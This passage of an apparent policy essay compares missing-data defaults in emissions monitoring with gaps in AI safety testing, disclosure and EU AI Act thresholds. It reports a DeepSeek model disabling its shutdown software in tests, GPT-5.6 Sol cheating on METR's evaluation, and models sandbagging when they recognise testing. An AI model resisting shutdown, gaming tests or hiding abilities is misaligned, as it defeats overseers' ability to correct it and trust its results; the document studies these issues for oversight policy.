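The substitute depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability. EPA (2021) defines availability as the percentage of operating hours with valid data, counted over the last 8,760 operating hours, which is a full year for a plant that never stops. The operator recalculates it every operating hour. For SO2 and CO2, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* prescribes these steps:

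| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
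| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The last step uses the maximum potential concentration, a worst case that the operator calculates in advance, for example from the highest sulphur content of its fuel. This step takes no account of the plant's own readings, and EPA says it is likely to overestimate emissions.

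Suppose a unit normally emits SO2 at 200 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 250, and its monitor has good availability. A 24-hour gap in the data counts as 24 × 200 = 4,800. A 25-hour gap counts as 25 × 250 = 6,250, because the higher value applies to every hour of the gap. The twenty-fifth hour adds 1,450, about as much as seven ordinary hours, so the operator has a strong reason to finish a repair within a day. Each hour after the twenty-fifth adds only 250.

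Low availability affects the operator for longer. A continuously running unit that starts at 100% availability drops below 95% after 438 missing hours (about 18 days), below 90% after 37 days and below 80% after 73 days. The missing hours stay in the calculation until the unit has run for another 8,760 hours. During that time, a new fault may lead to a higher substitute value than it would at a well-maintained plant.

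The steps depend on which quantity is missing. For NOx and flue gas flow, the operator uses 2,160 past hours at a similar level of output, so that a plant running at half power is not assigned values from full power. For oxygen, the operator normally uses low percentiles instead of high ones, since less oxygen in the flue gas usually means more fuel burned for a given flow. A plant with equipment that removes SO2 or NOx may use lower values for the two harshest steps if it can show that the equipment was working during the gap. The operator can thus use other evidence to lower the default without recovering the missing reading.

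New monitors have no past data, so separate rules apply for the first 720 or 2,160 valid hours. Operators cannot stay in this phase forever by failing to collect data, because the standard steps begin three years after certification even if the monitor has not recorded enough valid hours.

The EU formula is harsher on brief monitor failures because, from the first missing hour, it substitutes a value at about the 98th percentile of normally distributed readings. A US operator with a reliable monitor can fill in a whole day of missing data with an average. After repeated failures, the US rules become harsher, because they substitute either the highest of 720 readings, which is normally above the 98th percentile, or the maximum potential value, which may be far higher.

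### How often US plants use the substitutes

They rarely do. EPA (2021) counted about 181 million hourly records from 3,963 units between 2015 and 2019, and 99.4% of them contained measured data. The share of substitutes ranged from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for flue gas flow. EPA sorted the 1.1 million substituted records by how likely they were to overstate emissions:

| Likelihood of overstating emissions | Records | Share of all substitutes |
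|---|---|---|
| Low | 388,837 | 35% |
| Moderate | 246,793 | 22% |
| High | 468,781 | 42% |
| Other, decided case by case | 294 | under 0.1% |

The group with the most punitive substitute values is also the largest. Most monitors rarely fail, but the failures are often long or happen at monitors that already have poor records. Higher substitute values evidently don't prevent these failures.

EPA separately analyzed availability and found that the median monitor in 2020 produced valid data for 99.6% to 99.9% of operating hours, depending on which of the four main quantities it measured. These medians had improved or held steady over five years. Accuracy did not suffer, since EPA found that accuracy test results from 2017 to 2021 were within the required limits and constant or improving.

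Plants already had little missing data in the early years of the programme. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) reports that substitute values made up less than 3% of the 5.32 million hourly records for the second quarter of 1996, and that median monitor availability was 98%.

EPA argues that the graded rule gives plants an incentive to keep their monitors working, because substitute values can make them surrender more allowances. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because EPA's analyses have no comparison group of plants under a milder rule. The rule was in force for the whole period, so it cannot by itself explain why availability rose after 1996. Better instruments and more experienced staff could explain the rise equally well. The 2020 figures may also look slightly better than they should, because EPA temporarily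 changed the substitute rules that April for units whose quality tests the pandemic had delayed (EPA, *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*).

The United States has no national carbon market, so an overstated CO2 figure costs many plants nothing directly. Yet in 2020 median availability was 99.7% for CO2 monitors, almost the same as the 99.8% for SO2 monitors. If plants maintained monitors mainly because of allowance prices, the difference should be larger. The comparison is rough, since some states cap CO2 from power plants and many plants need the CO2 reading to calculate their NOx rate.

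European evidence also suggests that firms follow monitoring rules for reasons other than cost. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechêzlepretre and Venmans, 2023) estimates that regulators in the 31 countries of the EU trading system should have collected at least 13 billion euros in fines for excess emissions, but public records show only 2.1 billion. Compliance was high anyway, and differences in the likelihood and size of fines explained only about 12% of the variation in compliance. Regulators told the researchers that they often preferred helping firms comply to fighting them in court.

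### How firms can exploit a default

A plant can profit from a broken monitor if the substitute value is lower than its real emissions. The US rule leaves some room for this because it fills short gaps with the average of the hours on either side. Suppose the unit that normally emits at 200 parts per million burns a dirtier batch of coal for 12 hours, and its concentration rises to 600. If the operator schedules maintenance on the monitor for exactly those hours, the plant reports 200 throughout. The high concentrations also never enter the 720-hour record, so they do not raise later substitute values.

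An operator with an otherwise perfect record could do this for 438 hours a year, in gaps of no more than a day, without dropping below 95% availability. Its true average would be 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 600 = 220, so it would understate its emissions by about 9%. Nothing in the EPA data shows that any plant has done so, and tampering with a monitor is a crime. But an operator normally schedules its own routine maintenance, so it is hard to tell whether the timing was chosen to hide high emissions.

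The effect on the whole programme would be small. Records in the group least likely to overstate emissions, which includes the short-gap averages, make up 0.2% of the total. Even if the true value had been three times as high in every case, reported emissions would have been about 0.4% too low. A regulator could reduce the risk by using a high percentile from the first missing hour, as the EU in effect does, but that would overcharge every plant with a genuine fault.

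If the rules let a firm choose the default, it can avoid reporting higher emissions without breaking a rule or disabling a monitor. Producers 6 to 10 in the example do this openly, as do importers whose steel is dirtier than the CBAM default plus its mark-up. Part 75 prevents this by barring a plant from substituting data for any hour when its monitor recorded a valid reading.

A fixed figure can hide large differences between sites even when nobody can choose measurement instead. An earlier bill for the US methane fee included a voluntary certification scheme based on the work of Cicala and colleagues, but the version Congress enacted multiplies the equipment at a site by standard leak rates. A site with a faulty valve therefore owes the same as an otherwise identical site with a sound one. Cicala and colleagues cite remote-sensing estimates that methane leaks in the Permian Basin are 3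 to 15 times the amount in the official reporting system on which the fee depends.

Raising the default removes the advantage of staying silent but increases the reward for false proof. With a default of 5.5, producer 10 would save 4.5 tonnes by obtaining a certificate that showed emissions of 1. With a default of 10, it would save 9. Calel and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence of a similar response to higher fines. When fines increased in the system's second phase, misreporting appears to have risen among smaller EU plants, which faced less strict monitoring requirements. The analysis used Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many natural data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented numbers tend not to fit this pattern, though a poor fit can also have innocent causes. Still, a regulator that makes its default stricter should expect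 to need better verification as well.

### What small emitters pay

Small producers pay more per unit for verification, as do steel plants that sell little to the EU. If producer 3 in the example makes a tenth as much as the others but pays the same total amount for proof, its proof costs the equivalent of 4 tonnes per unit instead of 0.4. It accepts the first default, now about 5.7, and pays for nearly twice its real emissions. Once the cleaner large producers have certified, the default rises to about 7.9. The small producer then does better to certify, at 3 + 4 = 7 per unit, with more than half of that going to proof. The reset therefore raises its yearly cost from about 5.7 to 7 per unit, although its own emissions have not changed.

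Cicala and colleagues argue that voluntary certification is better for small firms, because rules that suit large sources would be too burdensome for many small ones. Voluntary certification is easier on small firms than compulsory measurement, since they can always choose the default. But that choice becomes less valuable if the default keeps rising.

A regulator could spare small producers by keeping their default at the original average. If the small producer were the dirtiest one, emitting 10 tonnes per unit, a fixed default of 5.5 would miss only 0.45 of the 46 tonnes emitted in total. So little is missed because a small producer's total emissions are small, but the hazards of a small AI developer's model need not be. The European trading system similarly allows low emitters simpler monitoring, and the signs of misreporting that Calel and colleagues found were among its smaller plants.

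## What is missing when an AI model is tested poorly or not at all

Emissions rules state exactly when an hour of data counts as missing. AI capability tests have no such agreed rule, so a reader of a system card often has to work out what is absent. The gap is sometimes obvious because the developer published nothing. In other cases, the developer published a score that looks like an ordinary measurement, which makes the gap harder to see.

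The releases of 2025 and 2026 show four kinds of gap. A developer may publish no test results, or publish them after people have begun to use the model. It may leave out a risk, a study or the final version of the model. It may run a suitable test without revealing everything the model can do. Or the test may be unable to measure a model that strong.

### Releases without published results

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in July 2025 that xAI had launched Grok 4, its latest model, without a system card. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results in its framework, the company policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. They add that Grok 4's cyber evaluation results exceeded the thresholds in a draft of that framework,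 and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August 2025. The model released without a system card therefore had a notable hazardous ability, at least by a standard xAI had once proposed.

If a card is missing, the company either ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs to run tests or only publish results it already has.

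Whether a system card is late depends on which release counts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page gives 14 April as the date of general availability on Google's platform, a week after the card's date. But if a company has already let the public use a beta version, a card published just before general availability is too late for the beta's users. The beta's release is the better date to count from, because people can misuse a beta as easily as a finished product.

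According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model (one of the most capable models). Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy the requirement. The law does not prescribe particular tests, so a developer can omit one and still comply.

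The largest count of missing results covers China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results at or before launch. These results included tests for toxic language and privacy, so the share of models with published tests of dangerous capabilities can be no higher than 3.6%. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model.

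The 3.6% figure needs some caution because the count goes back to 2021 and mixes the strongest models with many that probably posed little hazard. The companies may also have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The finding about frontier models is more informative because it covers the releases where a test would matter most.

Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing measurement later. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai and concluded that, at its release, it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download. CAISI judged these capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, and well below those of the strongest closed US models. A late result like this can warn defenders,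 but the developer cannot recall files that people have already copied. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still add safeguards after a late result.

### Tests that leave something out

A developer that publishes a long system card may still have skipped the most informative study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Anthropic among the top three companies but noted that the company's latest round of risk assessment lacked a human uplift trial, in which novices attempt a hazardous task with and without the model's help. The institute listed the omission as a deterioration.

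Companies also choose which risks to test for. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found that nine of twelve companies with published frameworks monitor between two and four areas of risk, and that most do not explain the choice. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas the researchers looked for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. None of the twelve described a process for discovering kinds of risk not already listed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example of what companies could miss: a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people would not think to test for.

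A developer may also have no direct test of an ability and use indirect ones instead. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks as a precaution. OpenAI read its policy as requiring extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on its own experts' judgement. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations".

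A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing the model without those safeguards. The dispute depends partly on how to read the policy, but how OpenAI handled the missing evidence is a separate issue. OpenAI had to check two conditions and lacked a good test for either. It assumed that the cyber condition was met and that the autonomy condition was not. Because the safeguards applied only if both conditions were met, the favourable assumption about autonomy was enough to rule them out, and the cautious assumption about cyber had no effect on them.

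A developer can also test a different version of the model from the one it releases. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold after more training, especially training aimed at the tested skill. SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now does business, states in its card for Grok 4.6 that the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise. The card also discloses supplemental training on data from Cursor, a coding tool, to improve the model's coding. If the company had run its cyber tests only before that training, they could have missed any cyber capability it added. A developer can state which checkpoint it tested in one sentence, which lets readers rule out this gap.

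Outside evaluators face tighter limits than the developer's own staff. The Beijing group Fangcun ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 and finished on 25 October 2026, eight days after the model's release. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave the group no funding, free computing or special access, so Fangcun used the same public interface as any customer. In the first week after release, customers of one online platform processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the model. Evaluators who work this way are independent of the developer, but they cannot warn anyone before release.

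Public access is good enough for studying how a model behaves towards its users, which is mostly what Fangcun did. It is less suited to measuring hazardous capabilities, because the public version may refuse the requests evaluators need to make.

### What weak elicitation hides

Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which new scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, greatly improved a model's test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that asks models to find and exploit flaws in software. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, a Google security project, the model exploited 71% of these flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

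Of the 95-point increase, 66 points came with the new scaffolding and 29 with the repeated attempts. The comparison covers one model and one type of flaw, and because the scaffolding changed several things at once, it is unclear which tool mattered most. Still, the comparison shows that the original 5% reflected the test set-up far more than the model's ability. An evaluator who had stopped at 5% could have honestly reported that the model almost always failed.

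The effect of repeated attempts is easier to calculate than the effect of tools. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. After ten straight failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is still 26%. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 straight failures. A system card that reports "no successes" therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

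This calculation accounts only for chance, and extra attempts cannot make up for a poor set-up. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know whether they have found the best set-up, because more training, new tools or a new way of interacting may always raise the score. For misuse by people, they accept the weaker standard that testers need to find only what real attackers could find. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state with specialists and money. If the developer publishes the model's files or someone steals them, attackers have much the same access as the testers.

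Barnett and Thiergart's example is from 2024, and newer models may be easier to test. They suggest that developers may train future models specifically to work as agents, so that they need less scaffolding, but they call this prediction very uncertain. Even if they are right, testing a model with single attempts would still understate what a persistent user can get from it.

More recent evidence shows that a small change of wording still matters. When Fangcun warned the DeepSeek model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. These tests measured behaviour rather than ability, but a card that gave either figure without the instructions would also mislead its readers.

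Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities when they count refusals as wrong answers, because developers train models to turn down dangerous requests. Suppose a model faces 200 questions about pathogens, refuses 120, and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. If the model knew the answer to every question it refused, its true score would be 90%. The 30% reflects what an ordinary user gets with the safeguards working, but a capability threshold concerns what someone could get after finding a way around them. Testers can solve this by using a version of the model without the refusals, but only the developer can provide one unless the model's files are public.

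Few companies promise much about elicitation. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for the elicitation methods described in its framework, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each, but five of the twelve companies got 0%. Seven scored 10% or less on allowing for post-training enhancements, meaning tools and further training that raise a finished model's abilities. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months for this reason. Without re-evaluation, a result that was accurate at release can become too low even if the model itself does not change. Some models may also perform worse when they recognise that they are being tested, and ordinary prompting does not reliably correct this.

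### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of a test suite

Even careful testers with good access may find that their test no longer works. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI had supplied the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning text. This access removed several of the gaps described above.

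METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by giving it software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Estimating it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where the model's ability stops.

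GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, although it says that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

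The testers had the same three options for a cheating attempt as for a refusal: count it as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it. The estimates differed enormously:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

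Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the top estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

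METR's standard method gives the lowest figure because it treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, although the model may also have been able to do the work honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a success can overstate what the model can do. For a hazardous capability, a figure that is too low may lead a developer to apply too few safeguards. The standard method is a reasonable way to score a test, since a cheating model has not done the task, but it is not conservative in the sense used in emissions rules.

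METR still assessed the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy.

The broken measurement therefore made the conclusion depend on indirect evidence. By contrast, METR had estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The top of that range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom with the standard method and almost 900 times if METR discards the cheating. METR filled the gap with a best guess,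 which may well be right. But the trend is least informative about a model that departs from it, and tests are meant to detect such models. The benchmark scores offer some protection against missing one, though they came from the developer.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was overt, because OpenAI had noticed the incidents and shared them. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether such a model has improved or is only avoiding detection, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

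A longer report does not solve the problem by itself. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also complained that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google said in its summary that it could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. That admission at least shows readers the uncertainty, which a single low score would have hidden.

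### How raters score missing information

Outside organisations that grade AI companies generally give the lowest score when a company does not address a topic. Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% to 100%, and gave 0% when a company did not mention a criterion. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies got 0% for promising not to interfere with the reports of outside evaluators. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that competitors had already made many of the missing commitments.

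Stanford University's index of AI transparency uses the same approach. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the company gets 0 for its methods of acquiring data, with the explanation "Not disclosed". Unlike a zero in an emissions account, this zero counts against the company because it is the lowest possible mark. The sceptical customer in Grossman and Milgrom's argument similarly assumes that a silent seller has the worst goods.

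The zero, however, is a rating of the company's documents, not an estimate of what its models can do. A company might get 0% for elicitation and have a harmless model, or score well and run its tests badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they assess only companies' written frameworks, they may underrate a company with strong private practices and overrate one that makes good promises and breaks them. They defend the method by arguing that companies ought to document these practices publicly.

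How much a company appears to disclose also depends on which documents a rater counts. SaferAI used to count all public material, including system cards. It now counts only frameworks, partly because counting everything would favor larger companies, which publish more. Under the new method, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another rater, uses a broader set of indicators and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Information that is missing under one method may be in a document that only the other method includes.

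The same omission does not always lead to the same grade. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in December 2025, but it names only DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as having failed on safety frameworks. The institute's reviewers evidently weighed other evidence too, and they praised Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting.

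Stelling and colleagues hope that poor grades will push companies to publish more. They may, but the grades carry no penalty. When Reuters asked about the institute's index, xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Google DeepMind said that it would continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities.

### Why developers leave gaps

Some companies argue that the tests are not good enough to commit to. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that a model might act autonomously or copy itself, because it says studies of these dangers use immature methods and often lack clear theories of how harm would occur. Much of the research deserves this criticism, but poor methods make a test's result uncertain without showing that the risk is small. Stelling and colleagues similarly allow that vague commitments may be pragmatic while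 the technical questions remain open.

The obvious reasons for a missing human trial are cost and time, since a trial can take months. Stelling and colleagues list competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety among the features that distinguish AI from older high-risk industries. Question sets are far cheaper than human trials, so cost is a weak excuse for publishing no results at all.

A staged release can reduce the conflict between speed and testing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, to allow time for capability assessments, and released it publicly on 9 July. METR's report had appeared thirteen days earlier. The pause did not produce a robust measurement, but it let the public read about the failed one before getting the model.

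Developers have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could serve as instructions for an attacker, and a test loses its value if its questions become public. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. California's law allows for these concerns by letting developers make necessary redactions in what they publish.

None of this prevents a developer from stating which tests it ran, on which version and with how many attempts. It can also share the details with a smaller audience. Anthropic, which got the highest mark from Stelling and colleagues for transparency about evaluation results, commits to publishing summaries and notifying a government authority if a model needs stronger protection than its basic standard.

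METR worked with OpenAI under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on the evaluation. METR thinks it is valuable that developers can share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and reasonable that they check reports for sensitive information. Both sides informally understood that the review concerned confidentiality, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

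## Where AI laws and company policies already presume a capability

A developer with missing or inconclusive test results still has to decide which safeguards its model needs. EU law partly answers this by presuming that a model is highly capable if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes applied the safeguards for a hazardous capability because their tests could not rule it out.

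### The EU's presumption from training compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers, the companies that place models on the EU market, if their general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The main criterion for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

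Regulators cannot easily apply this criterion to a new model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The Act therefore relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

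A provider knows early how much compute a training run will use because it has to reserve the computers in advance. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say providers should estimate the compute before the main training run begins. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations must therefore notify the Commission before there is a model to test.

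So the law presumes an untested capability, but only in a general sense. It does not presume that the model can help someone make a weapon or attack a network. The presumption also requires the provider to carry out the evaluation, whereas an emissions default replaces the missing measurement.

Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden shifts to the Commission, which must establish that a model belongs in the stricter class. It can designate a model using criteria in an annex to the Act, such as benchmark results, autonomy and the tools the model can use. Another criterion is high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex. That figure indicates how many businesses a fault could reach, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

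### What it takes to rebut the presumption

A provider may contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission. The provider must produce the evidence, and the Commission asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected tools as well. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is slightly above it has an easier case than one whose model is far above it.

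The Commission does not let a provider escape the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because the underlying model still poses the risk that the safeguards have to contain. This avoids treating a model's refusal to do something as evidence that it can't. The provider can still use the safeguards to meet its duty to reduce risk.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, so a provider cannot postpone them by filing a weak objection. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider.

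Acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was substantially incomplete or wrong. This matters most when the evidence was a forecast. Suppose the Commission exempts a model because the provider predicts it will score 60% on a benchmark where the leading models score 85%. If the finished model scores 84%, the reason for the exemption no longer holds.

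If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate its model anyway, and the provider may have to pay a fine. Providers whose models the Commission has designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months, but they must give new reasons.

The emissions rule in *Schaefer Kalk* failed because it gave the lime producer no chance to prove where its gas had gone. The presumption avoids that flaw. The legislature also wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into the Act, so the threshold does not raise that case's question of whether the Commission had exceeded its delegated powers. That question could arise if the Commission later changed the threshold.

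### A substitute threshold when the original compute is unknown

The guidelines also have a rule for missing figures, and it closely resembles a conservative default. It applies when a second company modifies a developer's model, for example by training it further on medical texts. The second company becomes the provider of the modified model if the changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. But many developers don't publish their training compute, so the second company may not know whether it has passed that threshold.

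A modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, must use a substitute threshold. If the original model carries systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³ operations. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations.

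Suppose a developer trained a systemic-risk model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another company modifies it using 5 × 10²⁴. If the modifier knows the original figure, its threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ and it takes on no new duties. If it does not, its threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ and it becomes the provider of the modified model. The guidelines then presume that this model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk.

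The substitute, a third of 10²⁵ operations, is conservative for a model that entered the stricter class by its compute. Such a model must have used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the true threshold is always higher than the substitute. The substitute can be too high for a model that the Commission designated despite a smaller training run. If the original model used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the true threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, and a modifier that used 2.5 × 10²⁴ would wrongly escape the duties because the substitute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

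The modifier can avoid the substitute by estimating the original compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, the two methods the guidelines describe. But the original developer, which knows the figure, loses nothing by withholding it and may have commercial reasons to do so. A tube maker that loses track of its steel under CBAM can at least look for its invoices, whereas the modifier depends on the developer. The modifier could choose a different original model, which might give developers some reason to publish their compute.

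The European Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could depart from it in a particular case.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The level of ability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the leading models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

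The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice made the same complaint in a statement published among the *AI Act Documents*. They had written their rules for about 5 to 15 providers because they understood the strict duties to apply only to the most advanced models, and they warned that the threshold might soon stop distinguishing those models from others.

A threshold that is too low makes more providers prove that their models lack high-impact capabilities. If the Commission raised it, a model that reached the frontier through better methods and less compute would fall outside the presumption. The Act allows the Commission to use benchmarks alongside compute, but providers can influence their own scores. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) presents a way of assessing high-impact capabilities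 that is meant to stop companies from deliberately scoring low on benchmarks. Testing a model badly does not lower its compute figure, though a provider can still misreport that figure.

### Safety margins in the Code of Practice

Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate that they meet the Act's duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote after the Act passed, comes closest to a general rule on doubtful test results. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a risk. They also commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

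Each signatory must divide every major risk into tiers of capability and decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, improvements after the test and safeguards that attackers might get around. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not release the model until further measures make the risk acceptable.

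Unlike the Kyoto factors, the Code does not fix the size of the margin in advance. Suppose a signatory places a tier at 50% success on a set of cyberattack tasks, and its model scores 40%. Adding 5 points for weak elicitation leaves the model below the tier, while adding 15 puts it above. The signatory could base the margin on its past errors. If outside testers had scored its earlier models 12 points higher on average than it did, the adjusted score would be 52%. The signatory must explain its margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

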